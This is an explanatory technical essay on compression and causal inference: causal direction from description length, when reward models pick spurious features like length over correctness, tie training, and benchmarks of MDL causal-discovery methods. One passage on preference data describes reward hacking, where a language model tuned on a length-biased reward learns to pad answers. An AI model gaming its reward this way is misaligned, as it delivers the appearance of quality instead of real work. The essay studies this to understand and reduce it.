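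For two variables, the proof compares log probability densities across environments. Each log density is the log density of the noise plus a correction for how the function stretches space. The correction is the same in every environment, so subtracting one environment's log density from another's removes it. The slope of this difference with respect to the effect is the product of a factor that depends only on the effect's own noise and a factor that comes from the shared function. Dividing the slope for one auxiliary environment by the slope for the other cancels the shared factor and leaves a ratio that is independent of the cause. The corresponding ratio for the cause generally depends on both noise terms, so testing which ratio is independent of the other variable reveals the causal direction.

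Montagna and Locatello tested a method based on this proof on simulated data with Gaussian noise and 3,000 observations per environment. The mechanisms were either linear or random neural networks. In systems of three variables, the inferred order ruled out about 10% of the true causal links, and in systems of twenty, about 30%. Four established methods for data from a single environment did no better than a random order.

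These results are compatible with the argument of Wendong and colleagues, who do not assume that the function stays the same. The theorem also requires every noise term to change between environments, so it would not cover the Gaussian table above, where only the variance of *X* changes.

### Causes as parts of a program

Wendong and colleagues ask what compression can still provide without such assumptions, and propose a weaker notion called *algorithmic causality*. We choose a class of programs that compute probabilities and a rule for selecting one of them, such as choosing the one that gives the shortest total description. *X* algorithmically causes *Y* if the selected program contains a step of the form "if *X* has this value, then *Y* has that value" and no step in the opposite direction.

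Algorithmic causality is a property of the selected program, not the data. Two programs can compute the same distribution while containing opposite steps, and changing the description language can change which program is shortest. This framework has no true graph to compare the program against.

Each program first stores general mechanisms with blanks, such as a rule that something falls at 9.8 metres per second squared. It then fills the blanks with features of the data, such as apples in Europe or iron balls in Asia. Finally, for each input, it selects the mechanisms that apply and multiplies their probabilities. Gravity differs slightly from place to place, so the program could store one value or several. The shortest description includes a second value only if that value shortens the encoding of the data by more bits than it takes to store.

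Suppose *X* has variance σ² and *Y* is *X* plus noise with the same variance. The earlier postulate about causes and mechanisms rules out *X* → *Y* because σ² appears in both the distribution of *X* and the mechanism that produces *Y*, whereas Wendong and colleagues allow compression to select a program with this structure. Unlike the earlier comparison of causal directions, their proposal therefore fits a learner that exploits every overlap it can find.

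### Storing a shared mechanism once

Wendong and colleagues prove two results about when programs made of separate mechanisms are shorter. Their Proposition 22 uses a language that stores each mechanism as a table. Only the first variable's mechanism differs between environments, and in each environment it ignores at least one of the other variables. One program stores that mechanism separately for each environment and the distribution of the remaining variables once. Another stores the full joint distribution for all the environments. As the number of variables or values grows, the ratio of the first program's length to the second's approaches zero.

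For example, take three variables with 16 values each, ten environments and 10-bit probabilities. The full table has 40,960 entries and takes 409,600 bits. The program with separate mechanisms has only 2,826 entries, but each needs 24 bits to make the products accurate enough, so it takes about 68,000 bits. Storing the shared distribution once instead of ten times accounts for about 55,000 bits of the saving. Most of the rest comes from ignoring one variable, which makes each table 16 times smaller.

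Proposition 22 does not compare an arrow with its reverse. With only two variables, its condition means that the first does not depend on the second at all, so there is no arrow between them to orient.

Proposition 23 is about reuse. Suppose a program has a library of *M* mechanisms and must choose one for each of *N* places, such as the distribution of *X* in each of *N* environments. Choosing separately for every place takes $N\log_2 M$ bits. Alternatively, the program can first list the *k* different mechanisms it will use and then assign them to places, which takes

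$$\log_2\binom{M}{k} + \log_2\big(k!\,S(N,k)\big) + \log_2 k$$

bits. Here $k!\,S(N,k)$ is the number of ways to assign *k* mechanisms to *N* places so that each gets used at least once. Wendong and colleagues proved that listing first is shorter if *k* is small compared with *N* and less than half of *M*, and that the advantage shrinks as *k* grows. With a library of 18 mechanisms and ten environments, the costs in bits are as follows.

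| Different mechanisms used | Listing them | Assigning them | Stating how many | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.3 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 18.3 |
| 4 | 11.6 | 19.6 | 2.0 | 33.2 |
| 7 | 15.0 | 24.8 | 2.8 | 42.6 |

Choosing mechanisms separately always takes 41.7 bits, so reuse saves many bits when there are two different mechanisms and none when there are seven. The same count applies to backward mechanisms, so under this proposition too, compression favours whichever direction needs fewer different mechanisms, even if that direction is not causal.

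### The synthetic experiments

Wendong and colleagues used a library of 18 mechanisms and ten environments in their first experiment. *X* takes values from 0 to 17, and *Y* is *X* plus noise, with the same mechanism in every environment. *X* follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, whose average rate can differ between environments. In three versions of the data, the ten environments had two, four or seven different rates. Each environment had only ten samples. The researchers took the direction from *X* to *Y* as given and asked how many rates the program should store.

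Choosing models by fit alone tended to recover the true number of rates, or sometimes a larger number. Minimising the total description length gave simpler models, with fewer rates and a slightly worse fit. In the version with seven true rates, the selected number tended to rise with more samples per environment.

A rough calculation shows why. Two of the seven rates were 10 and 12. Encoding data with a true rate of 10 as if the rate were 12 takes about a quarter of a bit more per sample, or 2.5 bits over ten samples. Storing a seventh rate adds about 1.9 bits under the formula above, and the experiment's score doubles this to 3.7 bits because the code must also mark where the program's description ends. With ten samples, storing the extra rate therefore makes the total description longer. With a hundred samples, it would save about 25 bits on the data, so the shortest description would include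 it.

The number of mechanisms that compression finds depends on the amount of data as well as how the world works. Storing one rate for two environments may be a good approximation, but it is not evidence that their true rates are equal.

The second experiment used the linear Gaussian case, with five environments and ten samples from each. The data were designed so that an exact forward description needs eight different numbers across the five environments. Converting these to the backward direction gives eleven, so the forward program can be shorter even though both fit equally well. Wendong and colleagues present description length as a way to choose a model when the cause is not identifiable, but report that choosing this way gave fewer mechanisms than the data contained.

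The three extra numbers are a reason to prefer the forward direction only if changes between environments usually affect few mechanisms. That is often plausible, but we cannot establish it from the data, because both directions predict the data equally well. Wendong and colleagues also accept that unlimited data would not solve the problem. The encoded data would then be far longer than the program, and any program that computed the right distribution would do equally well.

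### Reusable rules in preference data

For a reward model, some of these limits matter less, because we know that the verdict comes after the answer. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen explain that Markov-equivalent graphs contain the same links and differ only in the direction of some of them. Unlimited data could therefore reveal which features directly affect approval, even if the causal order among the features remained unknown. This would require that no hidden common causes exist, that the features vary separately, and that opposite effects do not cancel out the way they did among the raters who disagreed about length.

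If those conditions fail, compression may still find rules that work in many environments. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) argues that representations built around separate mechanisms compress best if the mechanisms are independent and each change in the environment affects only a few of them. A learner then has to update only the parts that changed. For example, if new raters cared more about brevity but judged correctness as before, a reward model organised this way could keep what it had learned about correctness and would need less new data.

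A reusable rule can rest on a spurious feature. Suppose that raters care about completeness, and that longer answers are more complete to about the same degree in every environment. The rule "the longer answer wins" then works for every group of raters and every topic, and a program needs to store it only once. The rule fails when developers tune a language model on the resulting score and the model learns to pad its answers, because padding adds length without adding completeness. The relationship between length and completeness did not change in this way in any training environment, so the rule's success there did not predict the reward hacking.

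The value of several environments therefore depends on what differs between them. In preference data, the obvious choice is to treat groups of raters as environments, but the groups may differ in the wrong way. If two groups judge similar answers but have different tastes, the mechanism from answer to verdict changes while the distribution of answers stays the same. In the earlier example of health and sleep in different countries, the mechanism stayed the same.

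Montagna and Locatello's theorem does not apply to ordinary preference labels even if we instead treat taste as a noise term, with a single function that combines answer and taste into a verdict. Groups with different tastes would then meet the theorem's invariance assumption, but the theorem also requires the noise behind the answers' features to change and the function to be invertible. The function is not invertible here, because the exact taste cannot be recovered from a verdict with only two possible values.

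Answers from different language models, judged by the same raters, would make more useful environments. Suppose raters choose the more complete answer 90% of the time, whatever its length. With one language model, the more complete answer is also the longer one in 95% of pairs. With another, which pads its weak answers, this is true in only 60% of pairs. The rule "the more complete answer wins" is right 90% of the time in both environments, so a program that uses it can store one figure for both. "The longer answer wins" is right 86% of the time in the first and 58% in the second, so a program that uses this rule needs two figures and still predicts less well. If the more complete answer were also the longer one in 95% of pairs for both models, the second environment would not help to tell the rules apart.

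The framework of Wendong and colleagues doesn't require anyone to label the environments in advance, because any variable can serve as the label. A program could store separate rules for different topics, language models or groups of raters, whichever made the total description shortest. Their first experiment suggests that when each group supplies few votes, the shortest description would tend to use a single rule for groups with slightly different tastes, and that rule might not describe any of them exactly.

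## Which features the shortest description of preference labels uses

So far, compression has served to choose between causal directions. In reward learning, we already know the direction because raters read the answers before giving a verdict, but we don't know which features of the answers affected the verdict. The shortest description of the verdicts can rely on different features depending on the number of verdicts, and those features need not be the causal ones.

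### Encoding only the verdicts

Imagine a sender who has many pairs of answers and the raters' verdicts on them, and a receiver who has only the answers. The sender needs to transmit only the verdicts. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe learning from labelled examples in this way, because the goal is to learn *P*(*Y*|*X*) and not the joint distribution. Kawakita and Takeuchi (2016), in *Minimum Description Length Principle in Supervised Learning with Application to Lasso*, start from the full description length of the inputs $x^n$ and labels $y^n$ and split it in two:

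$$L(x^n, y^n) = L(x^n) + L(y^n \mid x^n).$$

A learner that only has to predict labels can ignore the first term.

The earlier comparison of causal directions is impossible without that term, because both of its totals include the bits for the distribution of an input. Every rule a reward model could learn has the same direction, from answer to verdict, whether the rule is "the longer answer wins" or "the more correct answer wins". The theorems about direction therefore give no reason to prefer one of these rules to the other.

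Knowing the direction still tells us something. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, argue that if cause and mechanism are independent, extra inputs without labels do not help to predict an effect from its cause. More answers without verdicts would then tell us nothing about what raters respond to. (For a pretrained language model this independence is doubtful, since people wrote much of its training text and their writing reflects what they approve of.)

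Schölkopf and colleagues also consider what happens when the inputs change but the mechanism relating them to labels stays the same. A learned rule may still fail, because learning from finite data may favour a simple function that fits well where training inputs were common and badly elsewhere. A reward model that relies on length could fail in this way once a language model starts padding its answers.

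### Model cost and excess cost

To predict which rule a learner will choose, Marty and colleagues start from the two-part description length, which is the bits for the model *p* plus the bits for the labels. They average it over datasets of *N* labels drawn from the true distribution *p*\*:

$$L(p) + N\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p(y \mid x)\big].$$

The average cost of a label has two components. One is the entropy of the true label probabilities, which even someone who knew those probabilities would have to pay. The other is the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the number of extra bits that result from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. The entropy is the same for every model, so we can drop it. The learner then minimises

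$$L(p) + N\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*_x \,\|\, p_x)\big],$$

where $p_x$ and $p^*_x$ are the model's and the true label probabilities for input *x*. The first term is a fixed model cost, and the second is the excess cost per label multiplied by the number of labels.

The Bradley-Terry loss measures the code length of the labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on score differences, and the loss of that regression is a code length in nats, each about 1.44 bits. The loss of 0.20 in the earlier example, where the chosen answer scored 1.5 points higher, is therefore 0.29 bits. Minimising this loss reduces the excess code length, but the model's description length matters only if training also applies some compression pressure.

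The length of the model's description is harder to determine, because it depends on the description language. Even the universal two-part codes defined in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) agree only up to an additive constant, and a difference of a few hundred bits could reverse the comparisons below.

Marty and colleagues measure a model's description length relative to a particular learner, using *prequential coding*. The sender and receiver agree on a training procedure, and they encode each label with a model trained on the labels already sent. Early predictions are poor, so the early labels take more bits than they would with the final model. These extra bits add up to an estimate of the final model's description length. A rule is simple in this sense if the learner can pick it up from a few examples. For instance, a learner that guesses on the first 942 labels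 and then suddenly acquires a rule that is right 90% of the time uses about 500 extra bits. If it needs only 72 labels to acquire a rule that is right 80% of the time, it uses about 20.

These extra bits all encode labels, so it isn't obvious that they measure the model. Yang, Shi and colleagues proved that, for networks that fit nearly all their training labels, the extra bits are on average an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, under a code suited to the training procedure. A reward model that met this condition on noisy verdicts would have memorised the raters' mistakes, so for reward models the prequential estimate is better treated as a reasonable convention.

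*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains feature choice with two similar quantities: how well a feature predicts the labels, and how easily a network can extract it from the input. The description-length account also specifies how to weigh one against the other. With *N* labels, a rule that takes 480 more bits to describe shortens the total description only if it saves more than 480/*N* bits per label on average.

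Kawakita and Takeuchi extended a theorem of Barron and Cover that bounds a model's expected prediction error by how much longer its two-part code is than an ideal code, so minimising the code's total length gives the smallest bound. This error is an average over inputs from the same source as the training data. The theorem therefore supports using compression to predict further votes on similar answers, but it gives no assurance about the unusual answers a language model may produce when developers tune it on the reward model's score.

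### Length against correctness

In an invented example, raters care only about correctness but sometimes make mistakes, so they choose the more correct answer in 90% of pairs. The more correct answer is also the longer one in 87.5% of pairs. The longer answer therefore wins 80% of the time, although length doesn't affect the raters' choices. In this example, the rule "longer wins" takes 20 bits to state, and the rule "more correct wins" takes 500 bits.

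| Rule | Model cost (bits) | Cost per label (bits) | Total for 1,000 labels | Total for 3,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Longer wins | 20 | 0.722 | 742 | 2,186 |
| More correct wins | 500 | 0.469 | 969 | 1,907 |

With fewer than about 72 labels, the shortest description uses no rule at all. Length then gives the shortest description until the saving of 0.253 bits per label makes up for the 480 extra bits that correctness takes to state:

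$$N_{\min} = \frac{500 - 20}{0.722 - 0.469} \approx 1{,}900.$$

This is the lower of two data thresholds that Marty and colleagues describe. In general, it equals the extra length needed to describe the causal rule instead of the shortcut, divided by the length the causal rule saves in encoding each label. With less data, the learner should prefer the shortcut even though it predicts less well. The learner is working correctly in this case, because there are too few labels to justify the causal rule's longer description.

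Pairs in which the two rules disagree make up one eighth of the data but account for about four fifths of the extra bits the length rule needs. When the longer answer is also the more correct one, the length rule gives it an 80% chance of winning instead of the true 90%, which adds only 0.05 bits per pair. When the shorter answer is more correct, the length rule gives it a 20% chance instead of 90%, which adds 1.65 bits. More varied data can therefore lower the threshold, and Marty and colleagues mention more diverse training environments as one way to do this.

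Prior knowledge also lowers the threshold. If a pretrained language model represented correctness well enough that the rule took only 60 bits, the switch would come at about 160 labels. If correctness took fewer bits to state than length, the shortest description would never use length. But pretraining can also shorten the descriptions of other spurious features, such as a confident tone.

The switch at 1,900 labels is sharp partly because the example considers only two rules. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that their candidate models use separate features, whereas real networks shift gradually and can combine features. A network can also learn a rough version of a causal rule first. Suppose a rule that checks only an answer's final number took 150 bits to describe and predicted 85% of verdicts. This rule would replace the length rule at about 1,160 labels, and the full correctness rule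 would replace it at about 2,490.

Once a rule based on correctness has replaced one based on length as the shortest description of the labels, it remains the shortest however many labels we add. If we know which answer is more correct, length adds no information about the verdict, so a rule that used both features would take more bits to state without saving any on the labels. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call features like correctness *fully informative*, meaning that they contain all the information in the input about the label. They expect this to be true of most datasets that people label, because people usually look at the thing they are labelling and not its background. Preference data fit this description less clearly, since a verdict on an essay depends on many properties at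 once.

An accurate model can still use spurious features, even when the causal features are fully informative. Ahuja and colleagues give an example in which the causal feature determines the label exactly, yet many classifiers that also put some weight on a spurious feature make no training errors. Something similar could happen with reward models if raters never made mistakes. For example, a reward model might give one point for correctness and half a point for every hundred extra words. If the answers in each training pair differ in length by at most a hundred words, the correct answer always gets the higher score. But a wrong answer would get the higher score if it were three hundred words longer than the correct one.

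Compression can help here because describing the weight on length takes bits without improving any prediction. Ahuja and colleagues proved a related result for linear classification. They require a classifier to work equally well in every environment and also limit the information in its representation. When the training and test data overlap enough, this combination succeeds in cases where the first requirement alone fails.

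### When a more predictive rule replaces the causal one

Marty and colleagues also describe an upper threshold, beyond which the shortest description abandons the causal rule. As Grünwald (2004) explains in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, a two-part code comes to imitate whichever candidate compresses the data best as the data grow. The best predictor may exploit clues about which environment *e* an input came from:

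$$p_{\text{bayes}}(y \mid x) = \sum_{e} p(y \mid x, e)\, p(e \mid x).$$

This model infers the probable environment from the input and uses the correlations found there. It predicts training labels at least as well as the causal rule but can fail in a new environment.

To see how this could happen with preferences, suppose the votes come from two websites, each comparing answers from two language models. On both sites, raters like clarity as well as correctness, and one model writes more clearly than the other. The clearer model writes longer answers than the other model on the first site and shorter ones on the second. Length then helps predict votes on each site even when we know which answer is more correct, but in opposite directions, and the effects cancel out when the sites are combined. A reward model could use length only by recognising from a question's wording which site it came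 from.

If recognising the site and using length accordingly takes 200 bits, and doing so lowers the cost per label from 0.469 to 0.450 bits, the upper threshold is

$$N_{\max} = \frac{200}{0.469 - 0.450} \approx 10{,}500.$$

Between about 1,900 and 10,500 labels, the shortest description uses only correctness. Marty and colleagues call such a range a robustness window. Within this range, the limited data keeps a learner from exploiting the sites, which it would start to do with more labels.

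Marty and colleagues built a benchmark to test these predictions on neural networks, in which the task is to classify handwritten digits. They first set each label, sometimes wrongly on purpose, and then coloured the digit according to the label and the environment. The colour therefore carries information about the labelling mistakes that the digit's shape cannot provide. In preference data, the answers already exist when raters vote, so a vote cannot affect an answer's length. If length helps predict the votes even after accounting for correctness, there must be another explanation, such as a hidden common cause, a biased selection of pairs, or a causal feature that the learner has not represented. The upper threshold is therefore a concern for reward models only if the preference data have one of these defects.

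### A confounder that is cheap to exploit

Suppose instead that all the votes come from the first site, where the clearer model is always the wordier one. The model that wrote an answer is a common cause of the answer's length and, through clarity, of the rater's approval. If the learner cannot measure clarity, length is a partial proxy for it. The learner no longer has to recognise the site, so adding length to the correctness rule takes only 30 bits, for a total of 530. The combined rule uses 0.450 bits per label, and the figures for the two single-feature rules are unchanged.

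These figures are compatible if the longer answer is also the more correct one in about 82% of pairs and wins about 92% of those pairs, and if the more correct answer wins about 79% of the rest. The totals in bits are as follows.

| Rule | 1,500 labels | 1,880 labels | 2,500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer wins | 1,103 | 1,377 | 1,825 |
| More correct wins | 1,203 | 1,382 | 1,672 |
| Both features | 1,205 | 1,376 | 1,655 |

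The combined rule becomes shorter than correctness alone at about 1,580 labels, and shorter than length alone at 510/0.272, or about 1,880 labels. Correctness alone is never the shortest description, so the learner goes from using only length, the spurious feature, to using length together with correctness, the causal one.

Whether there is a robustness window depends on how many bits it takes to add the confounded feature. At the lower threshold of about 1,900 labels, the combined rule's extra accuracy saves about 36 bits. If adding length took more than that, correctness alone would be the shortest description over some range of label counts above the threshold. A window is unlikely in practice because length is so easy to compute. There might be a wide one if a reward model could exploit the confounder only by recognising obscure details.

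More data may eventually solve the problem if the missing causal feature is visible in the answer. Suppose a rule using correctness and clarity took 1,500 bits to describe and another 0.400 bits to encode each label, and length added nothing to it. That rule would replace the combination of correctness and length at about 19,400 labels. But suppose the site displayed each model's name and raters favoured names they knew. A reward model trained only on the answers could not learn this cause, because the names are not in the answers. It would keep using length as a clue to the name, however many labels it had.

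Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) proved that, for a linear model with small score gaps, DPO "generically" gives spurious features some weight if they correlate with causal ones, even though changing the spurious features would not change people's preferences. This appears to show much more generally that spurious features keep some weight even with unlimited data. But length and correctness were also correlated in the first version of our example, where the optimal rule gave length no weight.

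The two results are compatible because of the word "generically". Let δ be the vector of feature differences between the winning and losing answers. The theorem's equilibrium condition is

$$\Sigma\,\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\delta], \quad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^{\top}],$$

where θ is the change in the model's weights and β controls how far the model may drift. If μ and Σ could take any values, a spurious weight of exactly zero would be a coincidence. But they are not free to vary separately if verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model with true weights θ\* that are zero for every spurious feature. When score gaps are small, an answer's chance of winning is about one half plus a quarter of its true score advantage. Averaging over pairs then gives μ = ½Σθ\*. Substituting this into the condition gives θ = θ\*/β, so every spurious weight is zero, whatever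 the correlations.

The theorem therefore does not show that a spurious feature keeps its weight merely because it correlates with a causal one. Length keeps a weight if it improves predictions of the verdicts even after the causal features are taken into account, as it did with the two language models. It can also keep one if the model cannot express how raters use the causal features. For example, if raters always choose the better answer, however small its advantage, a linear score with small gaps between answers cannot reproduce that rule, and length may improve the fit.

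*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the same research, reports an experiment in which the researchers reversed the spurious correlations at test time. The neural network's accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. This is strong evidence that a spurious preference can persist despite a lot of data, but it doesn't show that one must persist whenever features are correlated. How often real preference data contain the necessary confounding is an empirical question.

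### When the features always agree

In the last version of the example, the more correct answer is the longer one in every training pair. "Longer wins" and "more correct wins" therefore make identical predictions, and both are right 90% of the time. Describing the labels takes 20 + 0.469*N* bits with the length rule and 500 + 0.469*N* bits with the correctness rule. The description that uses length is 480 bits shorter for every *N*, so compression selects the spurious feature.

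Only compression pressure gives a learner a reason to choose one rule over the other, and the choice then depends entirely on which feature is easier to describe. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains shortcuts by comparing how complex a function must be to fit the training labels using each cue. It cites toy experiments in which networks preferred colour to scale, scale to shape, and shape to orientation. Such an order of preference does not depend on which cue caused the labels.

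Testing on more pairs from the same source would not reveal the problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging reward models by their accuracy on held-out pairs, the calibration of their probabilities, and the behaviour of the systems trained on them. Only the behaviour of those systems could distinguish the two rules here, unless the held-out pairs included some in which length and correctness point to different answers.

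Near-perfect agreement between the two features has almost the same effect as perfect agreement. If correctness still predicts 90% of verdicts and length adds nothing to the prediction, the lower threshold rises quickly as agreement approaches 100%.

| Pairs in which the more correct answer is longer | Accuracy of "longer wins" | Labels needed before correctness gives the shorter description |
|---|---|---|
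| 87.5% | 80.0% | 1,900 |
| 99% | 89.2% | 19,300 |
| 99.9% | 89.9% | 190,000 |
| 100% | 90.0% | No number is enough |

If the disagreements are ten times rarer, the learner needs about ten times as many labels. A large dataset may therefore contain very little evidence about which feature matters. A few hundred pairs that each contain a short correct answer and a long wrong one could provide more evidence than a hundred thousand ordinary pairs.

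*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes a similar problem in simulated robotics. A Bradley-Terry reward model learned from comparisons in two tasks, picking up a cube and placing it in a bin. The preferred robot always handled the larger of two cubes, and within each task the larger cube always had the same colour. The colours were swapped between the tasks, which gave some evidence against a rule based on colour alone, but a rule that stored one colour per task would still have fitted every comparison. As the number of comparisons per task rose from 200 to 2,000, the model's accuracy outside the training distribution rose only from 57% to 69% for picking and from 67% to 77% for placing. When each comparison came with a written reason, such as that the cube was larger, the best method reached 91% for picking and 92% for placing with 2,000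 comparisons.

Moya and colleagues propose another remedy, *tie training*, which adds pairs of answers that differ only in features that should not matter and labels the winner at random. In the version of our example where length and correctness always agree, suppose a quarter of the labels come from ties between equally correct answers of different lengths. The longer answer now wins only 80% of the time overall, so the length rule takes 0.722 bits per label. The correctness rule gives each answer in a tie an even chance and takes 0.602 bits per label on average. Correctness then gives the shorter description after about 4,000 labels, whereas without ties no number of labels would be enough. In the neural network experiment, using ties for a quarter of the training pairs raised accuracy under reversed correlations from about 25% to about 70% once the training set reached 32,000 pairs.

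Tie training can work without anyone naming the spurious features in advance, as long as the tied answers differ in them, but someone has to recognise when two answers are equally good. If the people choosing the ties favour length, they will match long, weaker answers with short, stronger ones, and the random labels will train the reward model to ignore the difference in quality.

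## Tests of compression methods on data with known causes

Nobody can compute the description lengths that the theory compares, so its practical value depends on how well computable codes can replace them. Researchers have tested such codes on simulated data and on a public benchmark, the Tübingen cause-effect pairs. Each pair contains measurements of two real quantities whose causal direction seems clear from general knowledge, such as the age and length of an abalone. A method receives the two columns of numbers and has to work out which quantity is the cause, so random guessing would get about half of the pairs right.

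### Codes built from trees, counts and curves

The methods Origo, CISC and SLOPE follow the same procedure. For each possible causal direction, they encode the supposed cause, then encode the effect using the cause. They choose the direction with the shorter total encoding. All three assume no hidden common cause.

Budhathoki and Vreeken's *Origo* works with tables of zeros and ones. It gives each column a decision tree, which splits on the values of other columns and ends with a probability that the entry is a one. When Origo tests whether the columns in *X* cause those in *Y*, the trees for *X* can use only columns in *X*, but the trees for *Y* can use both. A greedy search adds a split only if it reduces the total number of bits needed to encode the trees and the entries.

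CISC, which Budhathoki and Vreeken (2017), in *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity*, designed for discrete data, encodes a variable by counting its values. If *n* observations include $h_j$ cases of value *j*, and *m* values are possible, the length of the code is

$$S(X) = n\log_2 n - \sum_j h_j \log_2 h_j + \log_2 R(m,n).$$

The first two terms give the number of bits needed to encode the data if we already knew the best-fitting probabilities. The last term is the number of extra bits needed because we don't know them, and it depends only on *m* and *n*. To encode *Y* given *X*, CISC splits the data into one group for each value of *X*, applies the same code to the *Y* values in each group and adds up the lengths.

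SLOPE, the method in Marx and Vreeken's *Telling Cause from Effect using MDL-based Local and Global Regression* (2017), handles numeric data. It fits a linear, quadratic, cubic, exponential or reciprocal curve from cause to effect, then counts the bits needed to encode the curve's parameters and its errors, with larger errors taking more bits. When a value of *X* occurs several times, SLOPE can also fit a local curve to the sorted *Y* values for that *X*, if this reduces the total number of bits.

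The table shows how the three methods performed on the Tübingen pairs. Each method's confidence is higher when the gap between its two totals is larger. SLOPE measures this gap relative to the size of the data.

| Method | Pairs | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy on the most confident pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origo | 95 | 58% | 75% on the top 8% |
| CISC | 95 | 67% | 100% on the top 22%, 80% on the top 45% |
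| SLOPE | 98 | 82.4% | 100% on the top 32 pairs, 90% on the top 74 |

Random guesses on 95 pairs would usually be between 40% and 60% correct, so Origo's overall result is compatible with guessing. Origo needs binary data, so Budhathoki and Vreeken tried several ways of converting the measurements and reported the one that worked best. Origo did better on simulated data, where its accuracy rose towards 90% as the dependence between *X* and *Y* grew stronger, but decision trees had generated those data.

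Marx and Vreeken turned the gap between the totals into a significance test. If one code matches the true source of the data, the chance that a given rival code is at least *k* bits shorter is at most $2^{-k}$. They used the midpoint between the two totals as the reference, so a gap of 20 bits counts as 10 and gives a probability of about 0.001. After correction for multiple testing, 83 of SLOPE's 98 decisions were significant, and its accuracy on those was 84.9%. It got nine of the other 15 wrong, so its low-confidence decisions were no better than guesses.

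A gap can also reflect an asymmetry that isn't causal. Budhathoki and Vreeken ran Origo on the words in abstracts of data-mining papers, and Origo drew an arrow from "neural" to "network", with a gap of 0.75 bits. "Neural" strongly predicts that "network" will appear, more so than "network" predicts "neural". But this doesn't show that adding "neural" to an abstract would make its author add "network".

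### The number of distinct values

CISC's formula has a surprising consequence. Let $h_{xy}$ be the number of times that *x* and *y* occur together. When we add the code for *X* to the code for *Y* given *X*, the terms that measure fit combine into

$$n\log_2 n - \sum_{x,y} h_{xy}\log_2 h_{xy}.$$

The backward total contains exactly the same expression, so it cancels. If the code for each group allows every value of *Y*, the forward total keeps only

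$$\log_2 R(m_X,n) + \sum_x \log_2 R(m_Y,h_x),$$

where $h_x$ is the number of observations with value *x*. The backward total keeps the same terms with *X* and *Y* swapped. These terms depend on how many values each variable has and how often each value occurs, but not on how the variables are related. We could shuffle the *Y* column, which would destroy any relationship with *X*, and CISC would still choose the same direction with the same confidence.

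Suppose *X* has two values, *Y* has ten, and 1,000 observations are spread evenly over them. The remaining terms total about 71 bits from *X* to *Y* and 74 bits from *Y* to *X*, so CISC infers that the variable with fewer values is the cause. If *X* has 100 values and *Y* has 1,000, the gap grows to roughly 900 bits.

Causes in the Tübingen pairs tend to be more discrete than effects, as *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2026) points out. Budhathoki and Vreeken treated every distinct measurement as a separate category, so differences in the number of categories could explain much of CISC's 67% accuracy. Their simulations generated each effect by adding noise to a function of the cause, which often gives the effect more distinct values than the cause.

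SLOPE may benefit from the same imbalance. It can use its local curves only where values of the supposed cause repeat, so when the true cause is discrete, it can use them more often in the correct direction. Without the local curves, SLOPE's accuracy on the Tübingen pairs fell to 72.1%.

### The cost of describing the cause

In theory, a method should count the bits for both the cause and the mechanism. Brogueira and Figueiredo argue that SLOPE and four similar methods estimate the bits for the cause only crudely, for example by assuming that all its values are equally likely. In SLOPE, the bits for the resolution of both variables appear in both totals and cancel, so the causal direction it infers depends only on the curves and their errors.

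To test this, Brogueira and Figueiredo predicted the direction of the Tübingen pairs using only the difference in description length between the two variables. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random pair where *X* is the cause than to one where *Y* is, so 50% is no better than chance. For the four methods they could test, the difference in description length scored between 49.0% and 55.6%, while the full methods scored between 68.1% and 80.5%.

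Their own method, rate-distortion MDL or RDMDL, estimates how many bits it takes to store the cause at a sensible precision. It first picks a bin width δ, as one would for a histogram, using the spread of the middle half of the data and the sample size. It then measures how quickly the entropy of the binned data grows as the bins get narrower. This gives a number *d*, which is one for a smooth continuous distribution and zero for a discrete one. The cost of *N* values is

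$$L(X) = N\,\frac{d}{2}\,\log_2\frac{1}{D}, \qquad D = \frac{\delta^2}{12},$$

so halving the bin width adds *d* bits per value. For the effect given the cause, RDMDL uses a single regression curve with Gaussian errors.

On the Tübingen pairs, RDMDL reached an AUROC of 82.0%, slightly above SLOPE's 80.5%. But it chose the right direction for fewer pairs, 71.9% against SLOPE's 73.3%. Brogueira and Figueiredo ran the original SLOPE code, yet their figure is nine points below the one that Marx and Vreeken reported. With three other standard rules for the bin width, RDMDL's accuracy was only 67% or 68%. The improvement over SLOPE is small and depends on which bin-width rule is used, which the theory doesn't determine.

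RDMDL seems to measure more than discreteness. When Brogueira and Figueiredo looked only at pairs where both variables had many distinct values, the description length of the cause achieved an AUROC of 73% by itself. But the theory also predicts that if one part of the total points in the wrong direction, the other part should outweigh it. The two parts pointed in opposite directions on about 30% of the benchmark by weight, and the total was right in only 58% of that portion.

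Some methods did much worse on some of the simulated data. On a set called MN-U, RDMDL was right for between 4% and 7% of pairs, depending on the bin rule, and SLOPE for 7%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so these methods were systematically choosing the effect as the cause. Two other description-length methods, bQCD and LCUBE, got every pair in MN-U right, but only 69.6% and 58.9% of the Tübingen pairs. Brogueira and Figueiredo suggest that methods score high on simulated data because their assumptions match the program that generated it. With new data, nobody knows in advance which method's assumptions will match.

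### Training speed as a causal signal

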